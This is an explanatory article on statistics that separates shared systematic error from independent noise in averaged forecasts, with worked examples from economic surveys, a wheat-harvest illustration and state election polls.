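# Shared systematic error and sampling noise in aggregate forecasts

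## The two parts of a forecast's error

An aggregate forecast combines several forecasts of the same outcome into one, usually through their mean, their median or a statistical model. For instance, the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters collects predictions of euro-area economic growth from a panel of experts every quarter, and readers of the survey look mostly at the panel's average. Some panels are much larger. In *Partial Information Framework*, Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015) describe a question from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that began in 2011, about whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade any of eight large French banks in the second half of 2012. On that question, 522 people made 1,669 predictions.

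Averaging forecasts reduces error because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, but it does not remove errors that the forecasters share. If every member of a panel overestimates growth, the panel's average will also be too high, and adding members with the same bias will not correct it. The error of an aggregate forecast therefore has a part that shrinks as forecasts are added and a part that does not. The usual formula for the uncertainty of an average measures only the part that shrinks.

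### Standard error, interval and coverage

A forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive error means that the forecast was too high.

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the averages we would get by repeating the whole procedure many times, with a fresh draw of forecasters each time. It can be estimated from a single set of forecasts. If the *n* forecasts are independent draws and *s* is their standard deviation, the estimate is *s*/√*n* (derived in the next section). A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average, and somewhat further when there are only a handful of forecasts, because so few give a poor estimate of *s*.

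Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. Someone who publishes 95% intervals for 200 outcomes should find about 190 inside them. If only 120 are inside, the coverage is 60% and the intervals are overconfident, whatever formula produced them. Testing the 95% claim requires a record of many outcomes, because a single outcome can only show whether one interval contained it. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), the international reference on how to report a measured value, uses nearly the same vocabulary. It lists a coverage interval with a stated coverage probability among the standard ways to express doubt about a result. It also warns that leaving out an important source of error, or a dependence between sources, can lead to wrong decisions.

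That warning applies to the standard error, *s*/√*n*, which describes how far the average would move if a different panel of the same kind had answered. An interval built from it estimates the average that an unlimited number of such forecasters would give. We cannot tell from the spread of the forecasts whether that average is near the outcome.

### A model of the error

It helps to give each kind of error its own symbol. Write e_ij for the error of forecaster i on outcome j, where an outcome might be inflation in 2019 or the result of one election. Then

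e_ij = m + c_j + u_ij

The term m is a constant bias, the same for every forecaster and every outcome. The term c_j is an error that all forecasters share on outcome j but that varies from one outcome to the next. The total shared error on outcome j is m + c_j. The remaining term, u_ij, is forecaster i's own error on outcome j, which is independent of the other forecasters' errors.

Constant bias is the easiest of the three to deal with. If a panel forecasts inflation half a point too high year after year, its past errors average half a point, and a user can subtract that amount from the next forecast. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) tries this correction on a central bank's published forecasts, estimating the bias as the average of the most recent errors over a window of fixed length. A valid correction can use only errors that were already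 known on the day of the forecast. For panels, Issler and Lima (2009), in *A panel data approach to economic forecasting*, developed a bias-corrected average forecast and a statistical test of whether the average bias is zero.

Such corrections are hard to make with a short record of past errors. If the error in the panel's average varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 2 points, sixteen years of errors give an estimate of m with a standard error of 2/√16, or half a point. A true bias of half a point would then be hard to distinguish from zero.

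Changing shared error, c_j, has two main origins: common information and events after the forecast date. *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO* (Lee and Seregina, 2022) plots individual forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey from 1999 to 2019 against actual growth and notes that forecasters tend to overstate or understate growth together. It attributes this to forecasters using the same public data and so making the same mistakes. *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity* (Lahiri, Peng and Sheng, 2021) defines the common component as the accumulated effect of all shocks between the forecast and the end of the target year. Even forecasters who made perfect use of everything they could have known would all miss by this same amount.

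The forecaster's own error, u_ij, covers the rest, such as a spreadsheet slip, an unusual model or a hunch. Satopää and colleagues argue that forecasters often differ because they hold, or choose to use, different information, and that these differences frequently matter more than anything like measurement noise. So not all of u_ij is junk. This changes little in the accounting of errors, but it affects how best to combine probabilities, which a later section covers.

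Econometricians have used versions of this model for decades. The closest is that of Lahiri and colleagues, who treat the error as the sum of an individual bias, a common component and an idiosyncratic error, though they measure error as outcome minus forecast, which flips every sign. Their model is also more flexible, since each forecaster may have a different bias and the bias may drift over time. Lee and Seregina allow for several common factors and let forecasters respond to them to different degrees, so a surprise in oil prices might cause an error twice as large for one economist as for another. The three-term version leaves out this detail. For example, it has no separate term for a lasting personal bias. The part that all forecasters have in common goes into m, and the differences between forecasters go into u_ij, where strictly they do not belong, because they recur from one outcome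 to the next. But the simpler version makes it easier to see which errors the forecasters share and which they do not, the distinction that matters most for an average.

### Unbiased over the years, wrong together on the day

The term c_j causes most of the confusion about aggregate forecasts, because it behaves like systematic error across the forecasters of one event and like random error across events. In an invented example, a panel's average forecast of inflation misses by +1.2, −0.8, +0.3, −1.5, +0.9, −0.4, +1.1 and −0.8 percentage points over eight years. The errors sum to zero, so the panel is unbiased by the ordinary test, and subtracting its average past error would change nothing. Yet the average forecast is off by almost 0.9 points a year on average, ignoring sign. In the fourth year, when it was 1.5 points too low, most of the members' forecasts were probably too low as well,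 and another hundred economists of the same kind would have given mostly low forecasts too.

Within one year, c_j is fixed, and adding more forecasts does not remove it. Across years it is a random draw, and its average tends to zero as the number of years grows. Lahiri and colleagues likewise assume that the common shocks have a mean of zero over time. When they split the squared errors of US growth and inflation forecasts into components, the part due to lasting bias was tiny compared with the common and individual parts. The euro-area chart that Lee and Seregina read as evidence of bias in individual forecasts shows the whole panel missing together, which fits a large c_j about as well as a non-zero m. On the US evidence at least, a small average error over many years is weak reassurance about next year's forecast, because most of the shared error averages out over such a long period.

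Weather and climate modellers face a similar difficulty in correcting a model's bias. A forecasting system regularly adjusts its model towards new observations, and the average of these adjustments, called analysis increments, gives an estimate of the bias. *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction* (2026) shows that a constant correction based on this average removes only the long-run mean of the model's error. If the error is positive in some states of the system and negative in others, much of it cancels in the mean, and removing the part that cancels requires a correction that depends on the current state.

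So a good enough model can predict and correct part of c_j if its value depends on something a forecaster can observe in advance, such as the state of the atmosphere. Alongside its constant correction, the Bank of Korea paper tests a modest version of this idea that uses the tendency of one period's error to resemble the last one's. Neither observed conditions nor past errors help to predict the part of c_j caused by a shock that no one could have foreseen.

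### Five forecasts of one harvest

We can learn little about the two parts of the error from the forecasts alone, as an invented example shows. In July, five analysts forecast a district's wheat harvest at 195, 198, 201, 202 and 206 thousand tonnes. If the weather holds, the harvest comes to 200 thousand tonnes. If a hailstorm in August destroys 9 thousand tonnes, it comes to 191 thousand.

| Analyst | Forecast | Error if the harvest is 200 | Error if the harvest is 191 |
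|---|---|---|---|
| A | 195 | −5 | +4 |
| B | 198 | −2 | +7 |
| C | 201 | +1 | +10 |
| D | 202 | +2 | +11 |
| E | 206 | +6 | +15 |
| Mean | 200.4 | +0.4 | +9.4 |
| Standard deviation | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

In the good season the errors scatter around zero and nearly cancel, so the average is only 0.4 too high. The storm adds 9 to every error. This raises their mean by 9 but doesn't change their standard deviation, because the errors stay the same distance apart.

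The 95% interval is also the same in both seasons. The standard error is 4.2/√5, or about 1.9. With only five forecasts the multiplier is 2.78 instead of 2, so the interval runs from 195.2 to 205.6. The value 200 is well inside this range, while 191 is more than 4 below its lower limit. In July, nobody could have told from the five forecasts which season lay ahead.

An error in shared data can produce the same common shift as a storm. Suppose the weather held and the harvest was 200, but all five analysts relied on an official estimate of the planted area that was too large, which raised each forecast by 9. The forecasts would then be 204, 207, 210, 211 and 215. Their standard deviation would still be 4.2, and their errors would match the right-hand column of the table. A single harvest could not show whether the 9 was constant bias or a changing shared error. If the official estimate is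 too large every year, the 9 is part of m and will show up in the analysts' record. If the estimate was too large only that year, the 9 is part of c_j.

Shifts this large relative to the spread occur in real forecasts. *Experts' earning forecasts*, a 2004 study of stock analysts' predictions of earnings per share in the United States and Europe, found that the forecasts were on average three to ten times closer to one another than to the actual earnings.

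### What the procedure redraws

The same error can therefore count as systematic in one calculation and random in another. In metrology, the science of measurement, the classification depends on which conditions are held fixed. *Appendix D1. Terminology* (1994), part of the guidance on uncertainty from NIST, the US standards institute, defines both kinds of error using the mean of infinitely many measurements of the same thing, made with the same procedure, observer, instrument and place. Random error is the difference between one result and that mean, and systematic error is the difference between that mean and the true value.

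If a kitchen scale reads 5 grams heavy, weighing a bag of flour on it a hundred times leaves the 5 grams in every reading and in the average. If the bag is weighed instead on a hundred scales from the same factory, each with its own offset, the offsets scatter and largely cancel. The original scale still reads 5 grams heavy, but its offset is now one random draw among a hundred. If the factory had calibrated all its scales against one faulty reference weight, though, the error from that weight would remain in the average. NIST's *Classification of Components of Uncertainty* makes the general point that a "random" component may become a "systematic" one, and the reverse, when the quantity enters the measurement model differently.

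A forecast error is noise if the procedure redraws it and systematic if the procedure holds it fixed. Asking more forecasters about the same outcome redraws u_ij but leaves m and c_j unchanged. Following the same panel over many outcomes also redraws c_j, so only m persists. Even m may change if the forecasters switch to a different method or data source. A standard error computed from the spread of forecasts on one question therefore cannot include c_j, but the standard deviation of the panel's past errors over many questions does include it.

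It is not always obvious which conditions to hold fixed, and two competent analysts can divide the same error differently. *Survey Statistics* gives an example in a January 2026 post on the "total margin of error" of election polls. A poll's mean squared error is the variance of its result around the value expected under the assumed conditions, plus the squared gap between that expected value and the vote. If the calculation treats the polling firm as a random draw, differences between firms count towards the variance. If it holds the firm fixed, the variance falls, and the squared gap rises on average over the firms.

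A stated margin of error means little unless the reader knows what the calculation allows to vary. The usual margin on a poll estimates how much the result would vary if the firm sampled different respondents using the same methods. Similarly, the usual error bar on an AI system's benchmark score estimates how much the score would vary if the benchmark had different questions but the same design.

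## How averaging treats independent and shared error

The error left in an average depends on the typical size of the individual errors and on their correlation, ρ, which is 0 if two forecasters' errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion. A negative correlation would help, because one forecaster's error would tend to offset another's. But *Combining Forecasts*, a review of the empirical research, reports that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, often highly so.

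### The variance of an average

Suppose that the errors of *n* forecasters all have the same variance σ² across many outcomes, and that the errors of every pair of forecasters have the same correlation ρ. Suppose also, for now, that no forecaster has a constant bias, so each one's errors average zero in the long run. The covariance between two forecasters' errors, which is the long-run average of their product, is then ρσ².

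The error of the average forecast is the sum of the *n* errors divided by *n*. To find its variance, square the sum and take the long-run average of every term. Squaring produces *n*² products. In *n* of them an error multiplies itself, and the product averages σ². In the other *n*(*n* − 1), one forecaster's error multiplies another's, and the product averages ρσ². Dividing the total by *n*² gives

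Variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

When ρ = 0, the variance of the average is σ²/*n*, and its square root is σ/√*n*. Replacing σ with the standard deviation of the forecasts, *s*, gives the usual standard error, *s*/√*n*. When ρ is positive, only the term (1 − ρ)/*n* shrinks as forecasts are added, and the variance never falls below ρσ².

In the notation of the previous section, σ² is the variance of the changing shared error, c_j, plus the variance of the forecaster's own error, u_ij. The correlation ρ is the share of σ² that comes from c_j, so the floor ρσ² is the variance of c_j.

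The shared part of the variance dominates once a modest number of forecasts are averaged. The two parts are equal when *n* = (1 − ρ)/ρ, which is 19 forecasts at ρ = 0.05. At ρ = 0.3, the shared part is already larger with three forecasts.

A well-known example from Bates and Granger's 1969 paper, which started the study of forecast combination, provides a check on the formula. It uses two statistical forecasts of the miles flown by airline passengers in 1953, whose monthly errors Liu and Vasnev (2026) reprint in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*. The two methods had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, while the simple average of their forecasts had 150. If their errors had been uncorrelated, the average would have had a mean squared error of about 96. The monthly figures imply an error correlation of 0.56. With this correlation and σ² = 192, the formula gives 192 × (0.56 + 0.44/2), or about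 150.

### The effective number of forecasts

The same result is easier to grasp as a head count. The effective number of forecasts is the number of independent forecasts whose average would be as precise as the average of the correlated ones. Setting σ² divided by this number equal to the variance above gives

Effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As *n* grows, the effective number of independent forecasters approaches 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.3, a panel of 20 is equivalent to 3.0 independent forecasters, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 3.3.

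Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out this equivalence for a decision maker who receives estimates from several sources with related errors. They focused on jointly normal errors, which they considered a reasonable approximation in many practical cases. As *Why Are Experts Correlated?* explains, they calculated how much uncertainty remains after consulting a given number of equally correlated experts, then solved for the number of independent experts who would leave the same amount. Clemen and Winkler called the resulting upper bounds "remarkably low". They also found that the value of consulting more sources can level off well below the value of knowing the outcome for certain. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, explained geometrically why one more correlated expert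 usually adds very little.

The effective number is most sensitive to ρ when ρ is small. Twenty forecasts are worth 20 independent ones at ρ = 0, about 10 at ρ = 0.05 and about 7 at ρ = 0.1. An analyst who treats a slight correlation as zero can overstate a panel's effective size several times over. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* reports a similar sensitivity when experts supply probability distributions instead of single numbers.

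For the same reason, making a panel more varied can help more than making it larger. Halving the correlation in a 20-person panel from ρ = 0.3 to 0.15 would raise the effective number from 3.0 to 5.2, which adding members at the old correlation could never achieve. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* similarly argues for training experts in ways that leave their opinions relatively independent, or else combining the opinions with a method that allows for their dependence.

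### How coverage falls as forecasts are added

Suppose that 20 economists forecast inflation, that each economist's error has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and that the correlation between any two economists' errors is ρ = 0.3. An analyst who assumes the errors are independent would calculate that the average forecast's error has a standard deviation of 1/√20, or 0.22 points. The true figure is √(0.3 + 0.7/20), or 0.58 points, which is 2.6 times as large.

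The analyst's 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.22, or 0.44 points, either side of the average. This distance is only 0.76 of the true standard deviation, so if the error is normally distributed, the interval contains the true value about 55% of the time. An interval with 95% coverage would extend 1.13 points either side.

For any panel, the true standard deviation is √[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] times the one calculated by assuming independence. The table gives the resulting coverage of nominal 95% intervals when the errors are normal, and the largest possible effective number at each correlation.

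| Error correlation ρ | Largest effective number (1/ρ) | 5 forecasts | 20 forecasts | 100 forecasts | 500 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 95% | 93% | 84% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 90% | 75% | 45% | 22% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 81% | 55% | 28% | 13% |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 71% | 42% | 20% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 66% | 37% | 17% | 8% |

Coverage falls along every row except the top one. The average improves a little as forecasts are added, but the stated interval narrows towards zero while the true error levels off at its floor. Even a correlation of 0.01, which a short track record could not distinguish from zero, reduces coverage to 58% with 500 forecasts.

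These figures slightly overstate coverage, because they assume that the analyst knows σ from the forecasters' past errors. Many analysts use the spread of the current forecasts instead. As in the harvest example, a shared error does not widen that spread, so *s*² estimates (1 − ρ)σ² rather than σ². In the example of 20 economists, this lowers coverage from 55% to about 47%.

### Unequal weights

So far every forecast has counted equally. Bates and Granger proposed choosing the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error. For two unbiased forecasts whose weights sum to one, the best weight on forecast 1 is

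w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two forecasts' errors. If the two are equally accurate, both weights are one half, whatever the correlation. In the airline example the best weights, calculated with hindsight from all twelve months, are 0.47 and 0.53. They would have lowered the mean squared error from 150.0 to 149.9.

With more than two forecasts, calculating the best weights requires the full covariance matrix, which has each forecaster's error variance on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of errors elsewhere. At the best weights, every forecaster's error has the same covariance with the error of the combination. If one forecaster's covariance were higher, moving some weight to the others would reduce the combination's error variance. Equal weights meet this equal-covariance condition exactly when every row of the matrix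 has the same sum, a result that Diebold, Mora and Shin (2026), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, credit to Elliott and Liao. The row sums are the same when all variances are equal and all correlations are equal, so the simple average is the best combination for such a panel.

The weights can also be negative. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) point out in *Too similar to combine?* that the best weight on forecast 1 drops below zero when ρ exceeds σ₂/σ₁, which happens when the two forecasts are highly correlated and forecast 1 is clearly less accurate. With σ₁ = 1.5, σ₂ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the formula gives forecast 1 a weight of −0.64 and forecast 2 a weight of 1.64. If the inflation forecasts are 3.0% and 2.5% respectively, the combination is about 2.2%, below both.

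This works because the two forecasts tend to miss in the same direction, and the less accurate one, forecast 1, tends to miss by more. If forecast 1 is higher, both are probably too high, and the gap between them indicates roughly how far to correct. In the example, the correction reduces the error variance to 0.78, compared with 1 for forecast 2 alone and 1.49 for the simple average.

Weights can cancel part of a common shock only if some forecasters respond to it more strongly than others. If every forecaster has exactly the same c_j, any weighted average whose weights sum to one still contains all of c_j, even if some weights are negative.

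In practice nobody knows the true variances and correlations, and small mistakes in estimating them can change the weights drastically. Suppose two forecasts have a correlation of 0.95 and σ₂ = 1. The best weight on forecast 1 is 1.45 if σ₁ is 0.9, 0.5 if σ₁ is 1.0, and −0.38 if σ₁ is 1.1. With ten years of annual errors, the standard error of the ratio σ₁/σ₂ would be about 10%, so an analyst could hardly tell these cases apart. An analyst who used a weight of 1.45 when the two forecasts were actually equally good would get an error variance of 1.07, compared with 1 for either forecast alone.

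Larger panels make the problem worse. Forty forecasters have 820 different variances and covariances to estimate, usually from a few dozen outcomes. Simple averages repeatedly beat combinations with supposedly optimal weights, a finding economists call the "forecast combination puzzle". Estimation error explains much of it. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), estimated weights are often further from the true optimum than equal weights are. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues add in their review, *Forecast combinations* (2022), that the potential gain from the best weights is often too small to offset the error in estimating them. They also report that estimating weights from data can bias a combination of unbiased forecasts.

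Unequal weights can still beat equal ones. Analysts often set negative weights to zero, which makes the estimates more stable, but Radchenko and colleagues found that zero is rarely the best cut-off. They chose the cut-off to suit the data and improved on the simple average of the European Central Bank's survey by more than 10% for inflation, more than 20% for unemployment and up to 20% for growth.

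Another remedy is to keep the weights unchanged and predict the shared error. Liu and Vasnev noticed that the combined airline forecast tended to miss in the same direction for several months in a row, with a correlation of about 0.54 between one month's error and the next. Adding half of the previous month's error to each new forecast reduced the mean squared error from 150 to 103, a larger improvement than averaging had brought. Twelve months is a tiny sample, but they also tested the correction on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, and a factor of around one half was a sound starting point there too.

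### Forty economists

The most direct evidence on how quickly averaging stops helping also comes from that American survey. It began in 1968, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990, and about 40 economists have taken part each quarter since then. Diebold and colleagues used its forecasts of output growth and inflation from the end of 1968 to the middle of 2023, at horizons of one to four quarters.

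They measured how the mean squared error changes with *k*, the number of forecasts averaged. Forty economists can form more than a hundred billion groups of 20, too many to check one by one. So for each *k* from 1 to 20, they drew a random group of *k* forecasters in every quarter, averaged the group's forecasts and calculated the mean squared error over the whole period. They repeated this 30,000 times, averaged the results and divided by the mean squared error of a single forecaster.

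They then fitted the equal-correlation formula to this curve by adjusting σ² and ρ. The table gives their estimates for the shortest and longest horizons. The mean squared errors are percentages of a single forecaster's, and the last row gives the level that the average's error would approach with an unlimited number of similar forecasters.

| | Growth, 1 quarter | Growth, 4 quarters | Inflation, 1 quarter | Inflation, 4 quarters |
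|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated ρ | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Average of 5 forecasters | 84.1% | 86.5% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Average of 15 forecasters | 81.5% | 84.2% | 60.8% | 65.5% |
| Unlimited forecasters | 80.1% | 83.1% | 58.0% | 63.0% |

The squared error therefore stops falling at roughly 80% of a single forecaster's for growth and 60% for inflation. Without squaring, the improvement is smaller. At the one-quarter horizon, the typical error for growth falls from 4.3 percentage points (at an annual rate) for one forecaster to 3.9 for an unlimited panel, and the typical error for inflation falls from 1.9 points to 1.5.

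The effective number of independent forecasters among 40 economists is about 1.2 for next quarter's growth and 1.7 for next quarter's inflation. If the errors were normally distributed, nominal 95% intervals that treated the 40 as independent would cover about 27% of growth outcomes and 31% of inflation outcomes.

Diebold and colleagues prove that the formula has to match the curve, whatever the pattern of correlations. Its almost perfect match is therefore no evidence that the economists' errors are equally correlated. Averaging over all possible groups of *k* gives every forecaster, and every pair of forecasters, the same influence, so the result depends only on the average variance and the average covariance. When Diebold and colleagues tested directly for equal variances and correlations, they rejected the hypothesis for both growth and inflation.

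Arithmetic also largely explains the finding that most of the benefit arrives with five to ten forecasters. Averaging can reduce mean squared error by at most (1 − ρ)σ², and an average of *k* forecasts achieves a share 1 − 1/*k* of that reduction. Five forecasters therefore get 80% of the possible gain and ten get 90%, at any ρ. The size of the possible gain depends on the data, and Diebold and colleagues connect the larger gain for inflation with the greater variety of models that economists use to forecast it.

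Their ρ also includes any constant bias, because they average the squares and products of the raw errors without first subtracting the mean. This probably matters little for American growth and inflation forecasts, since Lahiri and colleagues found that lasting bias accounted for a tiny part of the squared error. A more serious concern is that the sample includes the pandemic quarters of 2020. A few very large errors shared by all forecasters can weigh heavily in an average of squared errors, so the estimates may overstate the correlation in an ordinary quarter.

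### Unequal, clustered and changing correlations

The formula can be exact for a fixed panel even when correlations are unequal. The variance of the panel's simple average depends only on the average variance and average covariance of its members, so σ² and ρ need only be set to match those averages. But a value of ρ estimated from one panel may be wrong for another. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* notes that agreement between judges differs considerably across fields of expertise. Even within one survey, the pattern can vary with the quantity being forecast. Among ten economists who answered the American survey throughout the 2010s, Diebold and colleagues found that all the covariances of growth errors lay within 10% of their median. The figures for inflation were much more uneven, and one economist's error variance was about three times the median.

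Groups of similar forecasters are a common reason for unequal correlations. In an invented example, 20 forecasters belong to four schools of five, and each school shares a model. The error correlation is 0.8 within a school and 0.2 between schools, so the average over all pairs is 0.33. With σ² = 1, the variance of the panel's average is 0.36. Adding 20 more forecasters from the same four schools reduces it only to 0.355, whereas adding four new schools of five reduces it to 0.28. The equal-correlation formula predicts 0.34 in both cases because it ignores the grouping. The same problem can arise with a panel of language models, and a later section covers their correlations.

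Differences in school size also affect the weights. If 15 of the 20 forecasters share one model and the other five work independently, the rows of the covariance matrix no longer have equal sums. A simple average then gives the shared model's errors too much influence, and averaging within the large school first would usually produce a better forecast.

The correlation can also change over time. Diebold and colleagues suggest, as a question for future research, that ρ might rise in recessions and fall in expansions. We would expect something similar from the error model in the previous section, because a large unforeseen shock increases the variance of c_j without necessarily changing anyone's own error, which raises both σ² and ρ.

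Suppose that in nine years out of ten the shared error has a variance of 0.4 and the forecasters' own errors have a variance of 0.6, so that ρ = 0.4. In the tenth year a crisis raises the shared variance to 5.4 and ρ to 0.9. An analyst with a long record would find an average σ² of 1.5 and a ρ of 0.6, and would use them to calculate a 95% interval for a panel of 40. That interval would cover more than 99% of outcomes in calm years but only 58% in crises. Overall coverage would still be 95%, so the usual check would not reveal the problem.

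The formula also requires errors with a finite variance, and the coverage figures in this section assume a normal distribution. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, examined a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes and concluded that the errors appear to be very fat-tailed, meaning that extreme misses are far more common than under a normal distribution. His simulations show that averages of draws from fat-tailed distributions may not converge. If forecast errors behave this way, σ² might not exist, and adding forecasts could fail to steady the average even if every error were independent.

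## What election polls show

Election polls are useful for measuring shared error because several firms usually poll the same race, and their results can be checked against the vote count. In a two-candidate race, a poll that puts one candidate's share 2 points too high puts the other's 2 points too low, so the lead is wrong by 4 points. Academic studies mostly report errors in the share, while journalists mostly report errors in the lead, so the same error looks twice as large in a newspaper.

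### Four thousand polls

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) covers 4,221 polls that ended within three weeks of election day, drawn from 608 state-level elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. It excludes undecided voters and third parties, and compares the Republican's share in each poll with their share of the two-party vote.

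| | Senate | Governor | President (by state) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 241 | 188 | 179 |
| Polls | 1,646 | 1,079 | 1,496 |
| Root mean square error, in points | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| The same if respondents were random draws from the voters | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Coverage of nominal 95% intervals | 73% | 74% | 88% |
| Average absolute shared error, in points | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

The root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error, was about 3.5 points across all the polls, roughly twice what most published margins of error imply. For example, a poll of 800 people usually reports a margin of error of plus or minus 3.5 points, which implies a root mean square error of about 1.8 points.

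The errors averaged close to zero over the whole period, so constant bias does not explain the gap. Voters' late changes of mind explain little of it, because in a second set of 7,040 polls from the last 100 days of 314 campaigns, the typical error was about the same a month before the vote as a week before.

The remaining possibilities were that individual polls might be noisier than the theory of random sampling allows, or that all the polls of a race might share an error, which would favour one party in some races and the other party in others. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues checked the first by simulating unbiased polls with twice the sampling variance. The averages of these simulated polls were still closer to the results than the real averages were, particularly in races for senator and governor, which pointed to a shared error.

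To measure the two parts separately, they fitted this model:

y_i ~ N(p_i, σ_i²)

logit(p_i) = logit(v_r) + α_r + β_r t_i

σ_i² = p_i(1 − p_i)/n_i + τ_r²

Here y_i is the Republican share in poll i, which has n_i respondents and took place t_i days before the election, and v_r is the result of race r. The logit, the logarithm of the odds, keeps every share between 0 and 100%. α_r is the election-day error common to all polls of race r, and β_r lets that error change as election day approaches. The variance σ_i² is the ordinary sampling variance plus τ_r², which accounts for the extra variance from complex sample designs and differences between polling firms.

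Many races have too few polls to estimate these terms well. The model is therefore hierarchical. It assumes that the α_r of all races for one office come from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from the data, and pulls the estimate for a race with few polls towards the typical value. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues then took the average gap between p_i and v_r as the race's shared error. When they ran the model on simulated random samples with no shared error, it returned about 0.2 points, so the method probably accounts for very little of the 2.1 points for Senate races.

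These figures also give a rough estimate of the correlation between polls' errors. If the shared errors are approximately normal, an average absolute size of 2.1 points means a standard deviation of 2.6. Dividing 2.6² by the total of 3.7² gives ρ ≈ 0.5 for Senate polls, and the same calculation gives about 0.55 for governors and 0.36 for presidential polls. By the effective-number formula in the previous section, averaging any number of polls of one Senate race is no more accurate than averaging about two independent polls.

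### Why polls miss in the same direction

Pollsters have to guess which respondents will vote. Most firms use similar questions and rules for this, so unexpected turnout, such as an unusually large number of young voters, makes all their results wrong in the same direction.

Different polling firms also miss the same people. Telephone surveys miss people without a telephone, and nine in ten of the people pollsters do contact may refuse to answer. Firms usually weight respondents so that their age, sex and race match the population, so they share the errors that this weighting leaves. Supporters of the candidate who is behind are less likely to answer polls even after such weighting, and most firms in the study's period did not correct for this. Some respondents also misstate their intentions, perhaps because their candidate embarrasses them.

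The average shared error showed no clear trend from 1998 to 2014, even though response rates fell from 36% in 1998 to 9% in 2012. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that weighting corrects the most serious errors caused by falling response rates but does little to improve predictions of turnout, which was always the harder problem.

Turnout would also explain why polls of different races in one state tend to miss in the same direction. Many people vote for one party in every race, so an unexpected surge of Democratic voters affects the whole ballot. The correlation between shared errors was 0.45 for governor and senator, 0.50 for president and senator, and 0.39 for governor and president, excluding one extreme case from Utah.

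Tierney and Volfovsky (2022), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, argue that the study overstates polling error because its model allows opinion to change only along a straight line (on the logit scale) in the final three weeks and counts any other movement as error. They instead treat opinion as a random walk, a series of small unpredictable daily steps, that ends at the election result. Old polls then count for less in races where opinion moves a lot.

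In Pennsylvania in 2008, for example, many early polls showed strong Republican support. When Tierney and Volfovsky added these polls, the straight line became steeper and its end shifted toward the Democrat, so under the older model the polls appeared to have overstated the Democrat's support. The random-walk estimate barely changed. The older model's estimates of shared error were about 10% too extreme across presidential elections from 2004 to 2020, and about 25% too extreme across Senate elections from 1992 to 2020. Its estimates of the extra scatter between presidential polls were two to three times too large.

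Applying this correction to the Senate figure of 2.1 points leaves about 1.7, still nearly as much as the error from random sampling. The correction matters more for grading pollsters than for using their polls. For someone using a polling average as a forecast, it makes no difference whether the polls were wrong or voters changed their minds afterwards, because in both cases every poll misses the result in the same direction.

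### When a larger sample makes the interval worse

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives an exact formula for the effect of some voters' reluctance to answer, which holds for any sample, random or not. Suppose a sample contains n people from a population of N, a fraction f = n/N. Let X be 1 for a person who supports the candidate and 0 otherwise, and let R be 1 for a person in the sample and 0 otherwise.

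The sample average is the sum of R × X divided by the sum of R. Subtracting the population average from it leaves the covariance of R and X, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √[f(1 − f)], so

Error of the sample average = r × √[(1 − f)/f] × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of X, about 0.5 in a close race, and r is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and supporting the candidate. (Meng writes ρ for it, but r avoids confusion with the error correlation.) The formula is pure algebra and assumes only that respondents answer truthfully.

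Under random sampling, r differs from zero only by chance, typically by about 1/√N. This cancels the population size in the other factor, so 1,000 random respondents work almost equally well for a state and for the whole country. If people decide for themselves whether to answer, r need not shrink as N grows. The error is then r√(N − 1) times the standard error of a random sample of the same size.

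Meng guessed that all the late polls of the 2016 presidential election might together have reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. From a large academic survey of that election, he estimated an r of about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump. With these values, the formula gives an error of 2.5 percentage points, while the usual 95% margin for 2.3 million people is less than 0.07 points. A random sample of about 400 people would have been as accurate.

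A correlation of only −0.005 corresponds to response rates of 0.95% among Trump's supporters and 1.05% among everyone else. In an evenly divided electorate, Trump's share of that sample would be 47.5%, 2.5 points below his true share.

Suppose polls of different sizes all have this imbalance, so that their expected result is 47.5% when the truth is 50%. With 100 respondents, the standard error is 5 points and the 95% interval contains the truth about 92% of the time. This coverage falls to 65% with 1,000 respondents and to about 0.1% with 10,000. Meng calls this loss of coverage in large samples the Big Data Paradox.

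Weighting can reduce r, though Meng doubts that it often brings r down to the level of a random sample when the population is large. An analyst also cannot estimate r from the sample alone, because everyone in it has R = 1. The analyst needs the election result, or a similar past survey, to learn how far the people who answered differed from those who did not.

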